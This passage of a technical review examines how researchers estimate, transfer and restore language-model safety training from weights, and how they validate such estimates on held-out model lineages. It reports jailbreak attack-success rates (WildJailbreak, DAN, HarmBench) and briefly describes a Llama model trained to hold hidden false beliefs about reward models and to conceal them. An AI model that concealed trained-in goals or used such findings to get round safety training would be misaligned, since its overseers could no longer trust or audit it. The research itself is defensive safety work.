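The most basic obstacle is that different models can have weight matrices of different shapes. A matrix A fitted to weights with 4,096 rows cannot multiply weights with 5,120. Researchers can first fit a translation between the two models, but this loses much of the fine-tuning's effect. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) reports moving task vectors from T5-3B to the narrower T5-Large. Average accuracy on five language tasks rose from 42.4% to 55.0%, compared with 91.1% after real fine-tuning. Most of the gain came from two of the five tasks.

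Even when two models have the same shape, weights in the same position may not correspond, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Suppose a small network with two hidden neurons computes 3·(1·x) + 5·(2·x) = 13x for positive inputs. Swapping the neurons gives 5·(2·x) + 3·(1·x), which is the same function with the weights in different positions. Averaging the two networks position by position gives 4·(1.5·x) + 4·(1.5·x) = 12x instead of 13x. A layer of ten neurons has about 3.6 million possible orderings.

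Fine-tuning normally keeps the order of neurons, so this problem does not arise within a lineage. Across two lineages, a map tied to positions does not have the same meaning. If P reorders the rows of W and W′, the matrix that fits them changes from A to PAP⁻¹. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang et al., 2026) describes methods such as Git Re-Basin, which reorders one network's neurons to match another's before merging them. It also lists other changes that leave a network's function intact, such as rescaling weights when a later normalisation step cancels the rescaling.

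A good match between models may not help with the task at hand. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) studies maps between the activations of different models and concludes that better alignment does not mean better transfer of a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input.

The last obstacle is the small number of independent examples. Developers release only a few pairs of base and aligned models with the same shape, and pairs from the same developer tend to share data and training methods. Treating each layer as a separate example increases the count, but the layers of one model aren't independent because they went through the same training run.

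### Neural weight translation

Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) avoided these obstacles in *You Snooze, You Lose* by training their own pairs of adapters. They wanted to repair specialist adapters that people download from public sites, such as an adapter for medical questions. They started from seven base models in four families: Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion) and Gemma 2 (9 and 27 billion). For each model, they took about ten datasets in each of eight fields, including medicine, law and chemistry. For each dataset, they trained one adapter on the specialist data alone and another on the same data mixed with safety examples.

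The two adapters correspond to θN and θA in the definition of the safety effect, so their difference is a safety component. But the authors trained both adapters and chose the safety data themselves. Their experiment tests whether an unseen safety component can be predicted, and does not estimate what Meta or Alibaba did to its aligned models.

In each field, eight pairs were used to fit the translator and two were held out for testing. Each translator worked for only one base model and consisted of several networks, one for each shape of adapter matrix, that mapped the entries of an unsafe matrix to those of a safer one. Adapters for the same base share its neuron order. Because Qwen2.5 7B has 28 layers, 64 pairs of adapters provided nearly 1,800 examples for each type of matrix.

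Arazzi and colleagues compared four kinds of network:

- an autoencoder, which squeezes the correction through 128 numbers
- a conditional variational autoencoder, which adds a random draw to the input
- flow matching, which learns a path from unsafe weights to safe ones
- a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which predicts the correction directly

They used the first two as controls. The final system combines the last two with a weight g between 0 and 1, which a small "router" network chooses for each matrix:

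repaired matrix = (1 − g) · (flow-matching output) + g · (MLP output)

The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that led to an unsafe answer according to Llama Guard, for the held-back adapters.

| Base model | No safety data | With safety data | Flow matching | MLP | Router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.9 | 0.1 | 18.7 | 24.1 | 7.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.3 | 0.3 | 36.6 | 18.4 | 9.3 |
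| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.4 | 19.1 | 34.1 | 4.6 | 22.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 63.0 | 0.2 | 11.9 | 16.9 | 5.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 66.4 | 0.1 | 12.7 | 9.1 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.8 | 0.2 | 41.8 | 4.0 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60.3 | 1.9 | 39.4 | 2.4 | 19.1 |

Averaged over three judges and all seven models, the router cut attack success from about 70% to 13%. The corresponding figure for adapters trained with safety data was 1.4%, so the router closed about 83% of the gap. Accuracy on specialist questions fell by 3.7 points with the router and by 23.0 points with the MLP alone, which often refused harmless questions.

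Leaving a whole field out of the fit made little difference. In tests with academic, biomedical and chemistry adapters on four of the base models, the router's attack success rose by 0.7 to 6.7 points. This is encouraging, but the left-out adapters came from the same training procedure and safety dataset as those used in the fit.

The results were much weaker for 14 adapters published by other people. The share of coherent harmful answers fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. Twelve of the adapters improved and two got worse, by 4 and 6 points. One possible reason is that five of the 14 were made for instruct models, so the test applied them to a base they were not made for. Another is that different pairs of LoRA factors can give the same product, just as 2 × 3 and 6 × 1 do, but the translator handles each factor separately. It may have relied on patterns from its developers' training procedure that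 other people's adapters lack.

In one comparison, Arazzi and colleagues gave two earlier repair methods, SPLoRA and CSULoRA, the weight difference between the developer's instruct and base models as a guide to which parts of an adapter to prune or weaken. For adapters on instruct models, SPLoRA cut attack success from 54.1% to 46.8%, and CSULoRA cut it to 43.6%. The developer's difference helped little here, though these methods can only trim an adapter and do not add safety training to it.

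### Safer without being closer

To see what the four networks had learned, Arazzi and colleagues compared the step each one took with the step from the unsafe adapter to its safe counterpart. If m is the length of the network's step divided by the length of the needed one, and c is the cosine similarity between them, then

relative error = 1 + m² − 2mc

The first, second and last columns below are theirs. The relative error is calculated from the formula and is approximate because m and c are averages. The last column shows, as a percentage, how closely answers to harmless questions resembled those of the original adapter.

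| Network | Length m | Cosine c | Relative error | Similarity of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.25 | 0.07 | 1.03 | 83.9 |
| Flow matching | 0.23 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 83.9 |
| Variational autoencoder | 1.47 | 0.43 | 1.90 | 45.6 |
| MLP | 1.19 | 0.57 | 1.06 | 50.7 |

None of the networks moved the weights closer to the safe adapter, but flow matching still cut attack success by more than 50 points on Gemma 2 9B. Many different changes to the weights can produce refusals, so restoring refusals is not evidence that a method has recovered the transformation. An outsider who wants to know what safety training changed has to check the weights as well as the behaviour.

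The MLP reached its low attack rates partly by making all the adapters alike. The average cosine between adapters from different fields was 0.03 without safety data and 0.09 with it. It was 0.08 after flow matching but 0.91 after the MLP. Squared error encourages this collapse because the best guess for an unpredictable target is the average of the targets seen so far.

The router did better on the size of the correction. Its weight g correlated at 0.85 with how far each matrix needed to move. Some of this correlation may come from differences between matrix types, since one type both needed the largest corrections and received the largest values of g.

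Arazzi and colleagues also found that the safety differences from different fields were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.028. They conclude that no fixed direction can make every adapter safe, but the measurement doesn't quite establish this. Flow matching worked well with steps whose cosine with the needed ones was only 0.10, and if 64 safety differences have pairwise cosines of 0.028, their average has a cosine of about 0.13 with a new one. The comparison is rough, because the 0.028 describes the products of the adapter factors and the 0.10 may describe the factors themselves. Still, the baselines did not include adding the average difference, which is the simplest fitted rule.

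A low cosine also does not show that each field needs its own kind of safety training, since Altaf's two preference-training runs had the same goal and their cosine was also near zero. Training the same medical adapter twice with different seeds would show how much of the variation is due to chance.

### HyperSafe

Another approach is to predict a separate safety module and leave the model's weights unchanged. In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) took two models already aligned by their developers, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2 7B Instruct, and fine-tuned each on 22 datasets in areas such as mathematics, code and general instructions. They trained a small side network for each fine-tuned model. This network reads the model's internal activations, scores each prompt from 0 to 1, and triggers a refusal when the score is high.

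The next step was to train a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. Its input is a "fingerprint" of the fine-tuned model, which is the average activation at each layer over 50 ordinary prompts from the model's subject. It outputs a complete side network with 3% to 4% as many parameters as the model. All the side networks in the training set started from the same initial weights, which avoids the problem of arbitrary neuron order.

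Aliev and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on 18 datasets and tested it on the other four, repeating this for three splits. The table gives averages over the 12 held-out datasets, in per cent.

| Measure | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, HyperSafe | Qwen2, fine-tuned | Qwen2, HyperSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, BeaverTails | 22.4 | 0.1 | 19.2 | 0.1 |
| Harmful answers, AdvBench | 23.3 | 0.0 | 18.6 | 0.0 |
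| Harmful answers, HEx-PHI | 22.2 | 0.0 | 30.8 | 0.1 |
| Task accuracy | 69.3 | 68.5 | 73.0 | 72.8 |

The side networks were trained on other BeaverTails prompts, but not on AdvBench or HEx-PHI. Accuracy fell by at most about 3.5 points, for Llama on news classification and on Dolly's general instructions. These tasks use ordinary harmless prompts, so they are a weak test of whether the filter blocks harmless requests that look dangerous.

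HyperSafe adds a new filter, a side network with its own training, rather than recovering the original safety training. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 4.0% of the BeaverTails prompts, compared with 0.1% with HyperSafe. The authors made the fine-tuned models and the side networks that served as targets, and only the starting models came from the developers.

It is also unclear how much the filter depends on the individual model. When Aliev and colleagues replaced the subject-specific prompts used for the fingerprint, accuracy fell by up to 2.5 points on some tasks, but the harmful rate stayed low. A side network generated for an adapter-trained model also worked without changes on a fully fine-tuned version. The fingerprint seems to help the filter let harmless prompts through, but a nearly universal filter could account for most of the refusals. Giving every model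 the same side network would test this.

### When a difference transfers between variants

Experiments on model compression offer better evidence about developers' own post-training. Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) present ADAPT in *Thinking at the Right Size*, a method for making smaller versions of several aligned models while training only one. They copied about half the layers of the base Qwen3 4B into a smaller student model and trained it to imitate the full model, first on web text and then on mathematics solutions. Next they copied the same layers from an aligned variant and added the change in weights that training had produced in the base student.

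Write S0 and SA for the students copied from the base and aligned models, and δ for the change from training the base student. The new student is SA + δ, which we can also write as

SA + δ = (S0 + δ) + (SA − S0)

The last bracket is the developer's own post-training difference in the copied layers, so each ADAPT experiment also tests whether that difference still works on a shortened and retrained base model. The aligned models came from Alibaba, Ai2 and Meta, and only δ came from the authors' own training.

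For the Qwen variants, the students performed about as well on mathematics as students trained separately from each aligned model. They did slightly worse on instruction following and general knowledge, mainly in the variants that write out their reasoning. Much of that loss came from malformed markers around the reasoning, which disrupted the automatic scoring. Transfer was less consistent for Olmo and Llama.

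Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues looked for a reason by training a student directly from each aligned model and comparing its weight change with δ. The two changes were nearly the same size in every case, so the relative error is about 2 − 2c, where c is their cosine similarity.

| Aligned model | Cosine | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 0.73 | 0.54 |
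| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.30 | 1.40 |

Transfer was reliable for the models with cosines of 0.73 or more, partly reliable for the two reasoning models, and unreliable for Llama. When the cosine is below 0.5, adding δ moves the weights further from the target. The pattern makes sense, but it rests on seven models, only one of them a Llama. Using it to predict whether a transfer will work also requires first doing the direct training that the transfer was meant to avoid.

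Flow matching made adapters safer with a cosine of only 0.10, so a low cosine does not rule out a change in behaviour. Making a model refuse may be easier than restoring its ability to solve mathematics problems, since a refusal can take the same form for almost any request. The ADAPT tests cover mathematics, code, instruction following and general knowledge, but not refusals. The ADAPT code and models are public, so others could compare the refusal rates of S0 + δ and SA + δ to measure how much of the developer's effect on refusals survives the compression.

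### One safety vector in two sizes of Qwen

A safety vector can sometimes pass between models of different sizes. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, recorded a model's activations on 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. They scaled the result to length 1, giving a vector s, and changed every matrix that writes to the model's main internal stream:

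W′ = W + α · s · w̄ᵀ

Here w̄ is the average of the rows of W, and α sets the strength. For a typical input, the change pushes the output towards the activations that harmful requests produce, which makes refusal more likely.

The vector must have the same dimension as the receiving model's activations. Qwen2.5 14B Instruct and 32B Instruct have activations of the same dimension, so Abu Shairah and colleagues could swap vectors between the two models. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of three sets of attacks.

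| Model and attack | No vector | Own vector | Other model's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, WildJailbreak | 81.2 | 43.9 | 34.5 |
| 14B, DAN | 32.3 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 14B, HarmBench | 7.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 32B, WildJailbreak | 83.3 | 72.6 | 76.9 |
| 32B, DAN | 42.0 | 21.7 | 28.7 |
| 32B, HarmBench | 18.4 | 12.2 | 12.5 |

The 14B model gained at least as much from the larger model's vector as from its own, and its general benchmark scores changed little. The authors suggest that the larger model may represent safety more clearly. But the result is surprising because the two models' internal coordinates should not match if Alibaba trained them from separate random starts. The models may share more of their training history than is publicly known, or a change of this form may increase refusals even when its direction is partly wrong. Testing a random vector of the same length would help distinguish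 these explanations.

Alibaba trained both aligned models, so this test does concern a developer's own safety behaviour. However, the vector comes from comparing two kinds of prompt within an aligned model, not from comparing that model with its base. A base model may already represent harmful and harmless requests differently because it was trained on so much text about both. Calculating the same vector in the base versions of the two Qwen models would show how much of it was there before post-training.

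## Inferring training data that was not released

Anyone who has the developer's training data can rerun the training with and without the safety examples. When the developer has released the base and aligned weights but not the data, as Alibaba did with Qwen3 8B, an outsider can try to infer from the weights what the data was like. Researchers have built one method that finds public text with a similar training effect and another that estimates how much of each kind of text the developer used. They have tested both only on ordinary text, such as news stories and reviews.

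### Choosing public text by its training effect

*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents SELECT, which searches a large public collection for examples that would move the base model towards the fine-tuned one. It selects existing text because words, unlike pixels, cannot be adjusted in tiny steps until the weights match.

The search relies on gradients. The gradient ∇ℓ(x; θ) is the direction in which changing the weights θ raises the model's loss on example x fastest, so a training step on x moves the weights the opposite way. If θF stands for the fine-tuned weights, the match between one example and the whole fine-tuning is

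match(x) = −∇ℓ(x; θ0) · (θF − θ0)

A positive match means that training the base model on x would move it towards θF. The method has five steps:

1. Give each public passage to the fine-tuned model and keep its answer, such as a news topic, as the label.
2. Create artificial checkpoints on the straight line between θ0 and θF, because gradients change during training and the real checkpoints are missing.
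3. Compute each example's gradient at these checkpoints, for the last layer only, and compress it to 4,096 numbers with a random projection that roughly preserves dot products.
4. Pick examples one at a time, always adding the one that best turns the combined training step towards θF.
5. Train the base model on the chosen examples.

Picking examples one at a time avoids redundancy. Suppose a model has two weights and fine-tuning raised both equally, so the target direction is (1, 1). Examples A and B are near-duplicates that each produce the step (3, 1), while C produces (0, 2). A and B each match the target better than C does, but together they give (6, 2), whose cosine similarity with the target is 0.89. A and C give (3, 3), which is exactly in the target direction. The formula in the paper only adds up each example's dot product with the target, which would favour A and B over A and C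 by 8 to 6. The search presumably also compares directions, since otherwise it would pick the same examples as ranking them individually.

### How good the substitutes were

Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) on 10,000 examples from each of three classification tasks. They then chose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages as substitute data and trained a new model on them. The table shows the new model's accuracy in per cent.

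| Training data | AG News, 4 topics | DBPedia, 14 categories | IMDB, 2 sentiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 65.6 | 40.2 | 55.2 |
| Best matches, ranked separately | 48.0 | 20.5 | 53.2 |
| SELECT | 80.1 | 59.9 | 63.8 |
| True data | 88.3 | 88.0 | 80.9 |

SELECT closed 64% of the gap between random and true data on AG News, 41% on DBPedia and 33% on IMDB. The model trained on true data had ten times as many examples, so dataset size may explain part of the remaining gap.

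The fine-tuned model also labeled the random passages. Guessing would score about 25% on AG News, so copying the model's labels on random text accounts for about 41 of the 55 points by which SELECT beat chance. Morris and colleagues used a validation set to choose the best checkpoint from up to 100 passes through the data. An outsider would probably not have a validation set, so the accuracies may be somewhat optimistic.

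For ordinary text prediction, they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on web documents from MSMARCO, a collection built for search research. Perplexity was 3.3 after training on random passages, 2.3 after training on passages chosen by SELECT, and 2.0 after training on the true data. On the 1B model, the gradients were almost no help, since SELECT reached 2.61 and choosing the passages with the lowest perplexity reached 2.63.

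The selected text hardly resembled the true data. On AG News, a measure of distance in meaning was 1.07 for SELECT, compared with 1.11 for random passages. In a separate test, replacing the selected passages with true examples lowered it to 0.685. In the MSMARCO experiments, the distance was between 1.329 and 1.331 for every selection method. The selected datasets still had a useful effect, like the adapters that became safer without moving closer to the safe weights.

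Results also depended on the public collection SELECT chose from. For AG News, accuracy ranged from 36.3% when the collection held only Rotten Tomatoes film reviews to 81.8% when it held other AG News stories. Accuracy also rose when the collection included some of the true training data. This could matter for safety, because Ai2 took its safety prompts from public datasets and other developers may have used the same ones.

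### Estimating proportions with WARP

In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) estimate how much of the training data came from each of several known categories. They need the base model, the fine-tuned model and a small set of labelled examples from every category, but the examples don't have to match the original proportions.

WARP first creates 15 artificial checkpoints between the two models. At each checkpoint θt, it scores every labelled example by how strongly a training step on it would move the weights towards the fine-tuned model:

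score(x, t) = −∇ℓ(x; θt) · (θF − θt) / ‖θF − θt‖

The method rescales the scores at each checkpoint to run from 0 to 1 and averages them by category. With four categories and 15 checkpoints, this gives a 4 × 15 table. A simple version averages each category's scores over the checkpoints and converts the results into shares that add up to 100%. A stronger version trains a small neural network to predict the shares from the whole table, using examples from models that the researchers fine-tune themselves on known mixtures.

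Huang and colleagues tested WARP on BERT and GPT-2 Small with four datasets of 3 to 10 classes, treating each class, such as sports news, as a category. For each dataset, they fine-tuned each model on 40 mixtures of 5,000 examples. They used 32 mixtures to train the small network and the other 8 to test it, rotating which 8 they held out. The table gives the average error in a category's share, in percentage points.

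| Method | BERT | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every class | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Membership inference | 6.3 | 14.1 |
| WARP, simple version, straight path | 8.6 | 13.0 |
| WARP with network, real checkpoints | 7.4 | 12.1 |
| WARP with network, straight path | 4.7 | 10.4 |
| WARP with network, TIES path | 4.6 | 10.9 |
| WARP with network, spherical path | 13.0 | 17.2 |

The lowest errors are 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2. The GPT-2 error is only a third lower than the error from guessing equal shares. Membership inference, which is used to detect whether a developer trained on a particular example, did better than WARP in four of the eight combinations of model and dataset. Huang and colleagues gave it some advantage by setting its threshold to maximise detection accuracy.

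Surprisingly, artificial checkpoints beat real ones, even though the real ones reflect what happened in training. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a "smoothness gap". Random batches and changes in the learning rate make real training deviate from a smooth path, which makes the scores noisy.

The formula supports this explanation. On a straight path, θt = (1 − α)θ0 + αθF for some α between 0 and 1, so

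θF − θt = (1 − α)(θF − θ0)

The remaining path gets shorter but keeps the same direction, so WARP compares every example with that one direction. The direction from a real checkpoint also depends on its latest detour, and a network trained on only 32 mixtures probably has trouble separating those detours from the effect of the data. A smooth path is not enough by itself, though, because the spherical path is also smooth and did worse than the real checkpoints.

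### Themes and examples from the model's outputs

Other methods search the models' outputs for traces of the training data. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run the base and fine-tuned models on ordinary web text and list the tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most often. They tested this on a Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to hide them. The list pointed to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" appeared because one of the beliefs was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate.

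Diff Mining reveals themes rather than individual examples, and safety may be a difficult theme to detect in a mixed dataset. The method still worked when only a third of the training text was relevant, but safety prompts made up only about 5% of Olmo 3 Instruct's supervised data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that mixing in unrelated data mostly removed the traces that a similar method finds in activations. It also notes that results from models fine-tuned on one narrow subject may not carry over to chat training.

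The leading weight directions are a poor guide to how much data a model saw on a topic, and not only for Midjourney data in OLMo. Zhong and Raghunathan mentioned refusals in their descriptions of 5.5% of the leading directions in Llama 3.1 8B and 5.4% in Qwen 2.5 7B, and took this as a sign of a stronger focus on safety than in OLMo. But in OLMo's public data, they found that mathematics made up 4.8% of the supervised examples and 7.7% of the preference examples, yet it accounted for only 1.5% of the directions. They suggest that some training data has little effect on behaviour.

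Sampling from a released model can produce text closer to the original training examples. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, generated text from OLMo 2 and found many near copies of its supervised training data. They also extracted some reinforcement-learning questions word for word from another model. When they trained OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 generated examples, the resulting model came close to the original on most benchmarks but scored 0.50 instead of 0.66 on instruction following.

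They did not test refusals. They could recognise copied training examples only because the training data was public. Without that data, an outsider would have trouble telling a memorised example from a newly generated one.

### Different data, same weights

Even a dataset that matches the weights perfectly might not be the training data. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (*No Prior, No Leakage*, 2025) studied an attack that reconstructs training data from the weights of networks that sort inputs into two classes. They proved that, for two-layer networks, infinitely many datasets can satisfy the attack's conditions equally well. Some of these can be arbitrarily far from the true data if the true examples leave some directions of the input space unused.

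One construction replaces a training example with two others that have the same combined effect on the model's weights. In one dimension, an example at 10 could be replaced with examples at 8 and 12, each counted half as much, if the same neurons respond to all three. Prior knowledge can rule out many such alternatives, and SELECT uses some by considering only real text.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) argues that two datasets lead to the same set of possible models if batches from each can exactly reproduce every training step on the other.

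In practice, it is hard to find substitute data that produces exactly the same weight update as the real training data. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that updates from existing substitute batches differed from the true update by much more than hardware rounding could explain, often by several orders of magnitude. But checking this requires the weights before and after a single training step. An outsider with only the base and aligned models cannot make this check, and many rather different datasets may look like equally good candidates.

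### Using these methods to study safety training

SELECT could provide a usable training set for a new model that imitates an aligned one, but the new model's refusals would be weak evidence about the developer's data. The aligned model labels the public prompts, so it would refuse many of the harmful ones, and training on those refusals would teach the new model to refuse even if SELECT had chosen the prompts at random. A fair test would compare the selected harmful prompts with random harmful prompts labeled the same way.

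Retraining without the harmful prompts also would not give a clean version of θN, the model without safety data. The aligned model wrote the answers to the remaining prompts too, and those answers may reflect its caution.

WARP seems more directly useful for estimating the share of safety data, but its errors are still too large for that. With an error of 4.6 points, WARP could estimate the 5.1% safety share of Olmo 3 Instruct's supervised data as 0.5% or 9.7%. The outsider also has to list the categories in advance. Because the estimated shares always add up to 100%, WARP would assign the share of any missing category to the others.

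Neither team tested its method on models that had gone through preference training or reinforcement learning. SELECT needs a single target text for each example, which neither kind of training provides. Huang and colleagues leave open whether a straight path is still useful when training includes such different stages.

Both methods need the base weights, but *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) shows that outsiders can sometimes estimate a missing base model from several of its fine-tuned versions.

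Researchers could already test SELECT directly on safety data using public models. Ai2 has released supervised-stage versions of Tülu 3 8B trained with and without safety data. Researchers could use the difference between the two as the target direction, mix the safety prompts into a large public collection, and see whether SELECT finds them.

Testers could use OLMo 2 1B to extend the test to later stages, since Altaf notes that the data for its supervised, preference and reinforcement-learning stages is public. They would first have to decide what counts as safety data. According to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), none of the sources of the model's 378,301 preference pairs has a safety label, but some pairs reuse safety prompts from the supervised stage.

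## Testing the estimate on data held back

A flexible rule can match every model researchers used to fit it and still be wrong about a new one. To guard against this, researchers use split-sample validation, fitting the rule to part of their data and testing it only on the rest. The choice of held-out data matters as much as the score, because a rule can predict results on new prompts almost perfectly and still fail on a new family of models.

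### The procedure

Suppose a team wants to predict the safety effect S of a released model from its weight difference Δ. The steps are:

1. Fix the target quantity, including the prompts, the judge and the sampling temperature.
2. Divide the data in two before tuning anything.
3. Fit the rule to the first part. Every choice that depends on results belongs in this step, such as the scale λ or the number of directions to keep.
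4. Freeze the rule.
5. Score it once on the second part.
6. Score a simple baseline on the same part, such as always guessing the average effect from the first part.

Step 5 requires true values to compare with the predictions. For S, this requires θN, the model trained without the safety data. Researchers have to train nearly all of these test models themselves, apart from Ai2's no-safety version of Tülu 3 8B, which covers only the supervised stage.

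The team should score the rule only once because picking the best of several scores introduces a bias. Suppose the team tries 20 equally good settings and each score has a standard error of 2.8 points, as it would with 200 prompts and a harmful-answer rate of 20%. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will look about 5 points better than it is. The bias is smaller when every setting is tested on the same prompts, because the errors are then partly correlated. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) counts any data used to choose settings as development data, even if it was labelled a test set.

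### Comparing the error with a guess

An error of 5 points is good if models differ by 30 points and useless if they differ by 4. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample $R^2$*, therefore define the out-of-sample R² as a comparison between two predictors:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the rule) / (mean squared error of guessing the mean)

A perfect rule has an R² of 1, and a rule that does no better than guessing the mean has an R² of 0. R² has no lower limit, because a rule can be arbitrarily worse than guessing the mean. The relative error used earlier for predicted weights is similar, but its baseline is leaving the weights unchanged. When the measured effects contain noise, the highest R² a rule can be expected to reach is the noise ceiling, which is below 1.

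### What to hold back

A team can hold back prompts, training datasets, models or whole lineages. Each choice supports a different claim.

| Held back | Claim that a good score supports |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The estimate holds for the same models on other prompts from the same source |
| Training datasets | It holds after training on data that played no part in the fit |
| Models | It holds for another model from a familiar lineage |
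| Whole lineages | It holds for models whose base is unrelated to any in the fit |

Aliev and colleagues tested HyperSafe on fine-tuning datasets that they had left out of the fit, but the test models all came from the same two aligned models as the rest. The test therefore doesn't show whether HyperSafe works on models derived from a different aligned model. Someone who has fitted a rule to Llama and Gemma and wants to apply it to Qwen3 8B needs a test that leaves out whole model lineages.

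Repeating the wrong split many times makes the estimate more stable but does not correct it. Baygin and colleagues explain this with medical data, where one patient may contribute many recordings. If the recordings are split at random, the same patient can appear in both the fitting data and the test data, and a classifier can score well by recognising the patient. Similarly, a test that mixes data from all the medical centres cannot show how the classifier would do at a new one.

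### Twelve models in four lineages

Consider a hypothetical study of 12 aligned models whose true safety effects, in percentage points, are:

| Lineage | Three models | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 23, 26, 29 | 26 |
| B | 33, 36, 39 | 36 |
| C | 45, 48, 51 | 48 |
| D | 47, 50, 53 | 50 |

The overall mean is 40, and always guessing 40 misses by 10 points (root mean square). The team first holds back half the prompts. It fits a rule to all 12 models on the other half and predicts their effects on the prompts it held back. The error is 2 points, so

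R² = 1 − 2²/10² = 0.96

The team then leaves out one lineage at a time, fits the rule to the other nine models and predicts the missing three. Now the error is 11 points:

R² = 1 − 11²/10² = −0.21

Both results can be true because the rule can pass the prompt test without capturing anything about safety training. It was fitted on every model, so it could reproduce each model's score from the first half without using the weights. If sampling gives each half an error of 1.4 points, the two halves will differ by about 2 points from sampling alone, and a list of the 12 first-half scores would predict the second half as well as the rule does. The 0.96 shows that the measurements are repeatable.

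The rule can't use memorized scores to predict a lineage held out of its training data. If it has only learned to tell lineages apart, it may treat the held-out lineage as the most similar one in that data. For example, if lineage A were held out, the rule might predict B's average of 36, about 10 points too high.

Holding out one model at a time overstates the estimate's accuracy because the model's siblings stay in the fit. A rule that predicts each model from the average of its two siblings misses by only 3.7 points, for an R² of about 0.87. This rule uses no information about safety training except which models are related.

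The score of −0.21 also depends on the choice of mean. The overall mean of 40 includes the effect that the team is trying to predict, which would be unknown for a new lineage. Guessing the average of the other three lineages misses by 13.2 points, and against that baseline the same 11-point error gives an R² of 0.30. This is closer to the definition that Hawinkel and colleagues use, in which the mean comes from the fitting data. The rule beats the three-lineage average, but 11 points is still a large error for effects between 23 and 53. With so few lineages, a team should report the error in points and say exactly how it calculated the baseline.

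### Cross-fitting

Permanently holding back a third of the 12 models would leave only eight for fitting the rule. Cross-fitting avoids this by rotating which models are held back. The team divides the models into groups, fits the rule to all but one group, uses it to make predictions for the remaining group, and repeats until every model has a prediction from a rule fitted without it. When the groups are lineages, this is the leave-one-lineage-out test described above.

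The team should combine the squared errors from all groups before calculating R². If it calculates R² separately for lineage A, the denominator is the variance of A's three models around their own mean, which is only 9. An 11-point error then gives an R² of 1 − 121/9 = −12.4, mainly because the three models are so alike.

Choosing settings requires a second rotation inside the first. Suppose the team has 20 settings to choose from. With lineage D held back, it leaves out A, B and C in turn, finds the setting with the lowest error, refits the rule to all three and then predicts D. Four outer rounds with three inner rounds each take 4 × (3 × 20 + 1) = 244 fits, by the formula in Baygin and colleagues. That is easy for a small regression but takes a lot of compute if each fit means training a language model. The result applies to the whole procedure, including the choice of setting, because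 each round may produce a different rule.

Rotation does not add lineages. As Baygin and colleagues point out, 600 recordings of brain activity from 30 people are only 30 independent cases for a claim about new people. The hypothetical study has 12 models and perhaps thousands of answers, but only four independent cases for a claim about new lineages. If models in a lineage share the same error, and the four errors are independent and normally distributed, a measured error of 11 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 32 points.

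Studies that predict ordinary benchmark scores show how much the loss of accuracy on a new lineage can vary. They usually define a family by its developer or name, which is only roughly the same as a lineage. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) predicts a model's missing scores from a few known ones. For most of its collections of scores, predictions were worse for an unseen family than in ordinary cross-validation. On one collection, R² was 0.868 for one held-back family and 0.318 for another, so an average over families would poorly predict the accuracy for a new one.

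*ModelLens* (2026), which ranks models for a given task, found a much smaller loss from leaving modern families out of training. Its main ranking measures changed by less than 5 percentage points, and one measure improved slightly. Leaving out the Yi and Granite families made almost no difference, apparently because their performance resembled that of models still in the training data. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) also leaves out whole families, with 19 to 59 models in each. Enough benchmark results are public for that kind of test, but far fewer safety effects with a known θN are available.

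### Hidden relatives and repeated prompts

Leakage occurs when information about the held-back part reaches the fit. Shared ancestry can easily cause this. If the team in the example held back four of the 12 models at random, each would have a 95% chance of still having a sibling in the fitting data. Shared ancestry is also common in real collections. According to *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (2024), half of the public models on the sharing site Hugging Face belong to 20 trees, where a tree is a set of models descended from the same starting weights.

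The same paper trained networks that take a model's weights as input. Their accuracy was 0.844 when all the models came from one tree but 0.502, close to chance, when the models came from many. A rule based on Δ may have the same problem, so success within one tree is weak evidence that the rule will work outside it.

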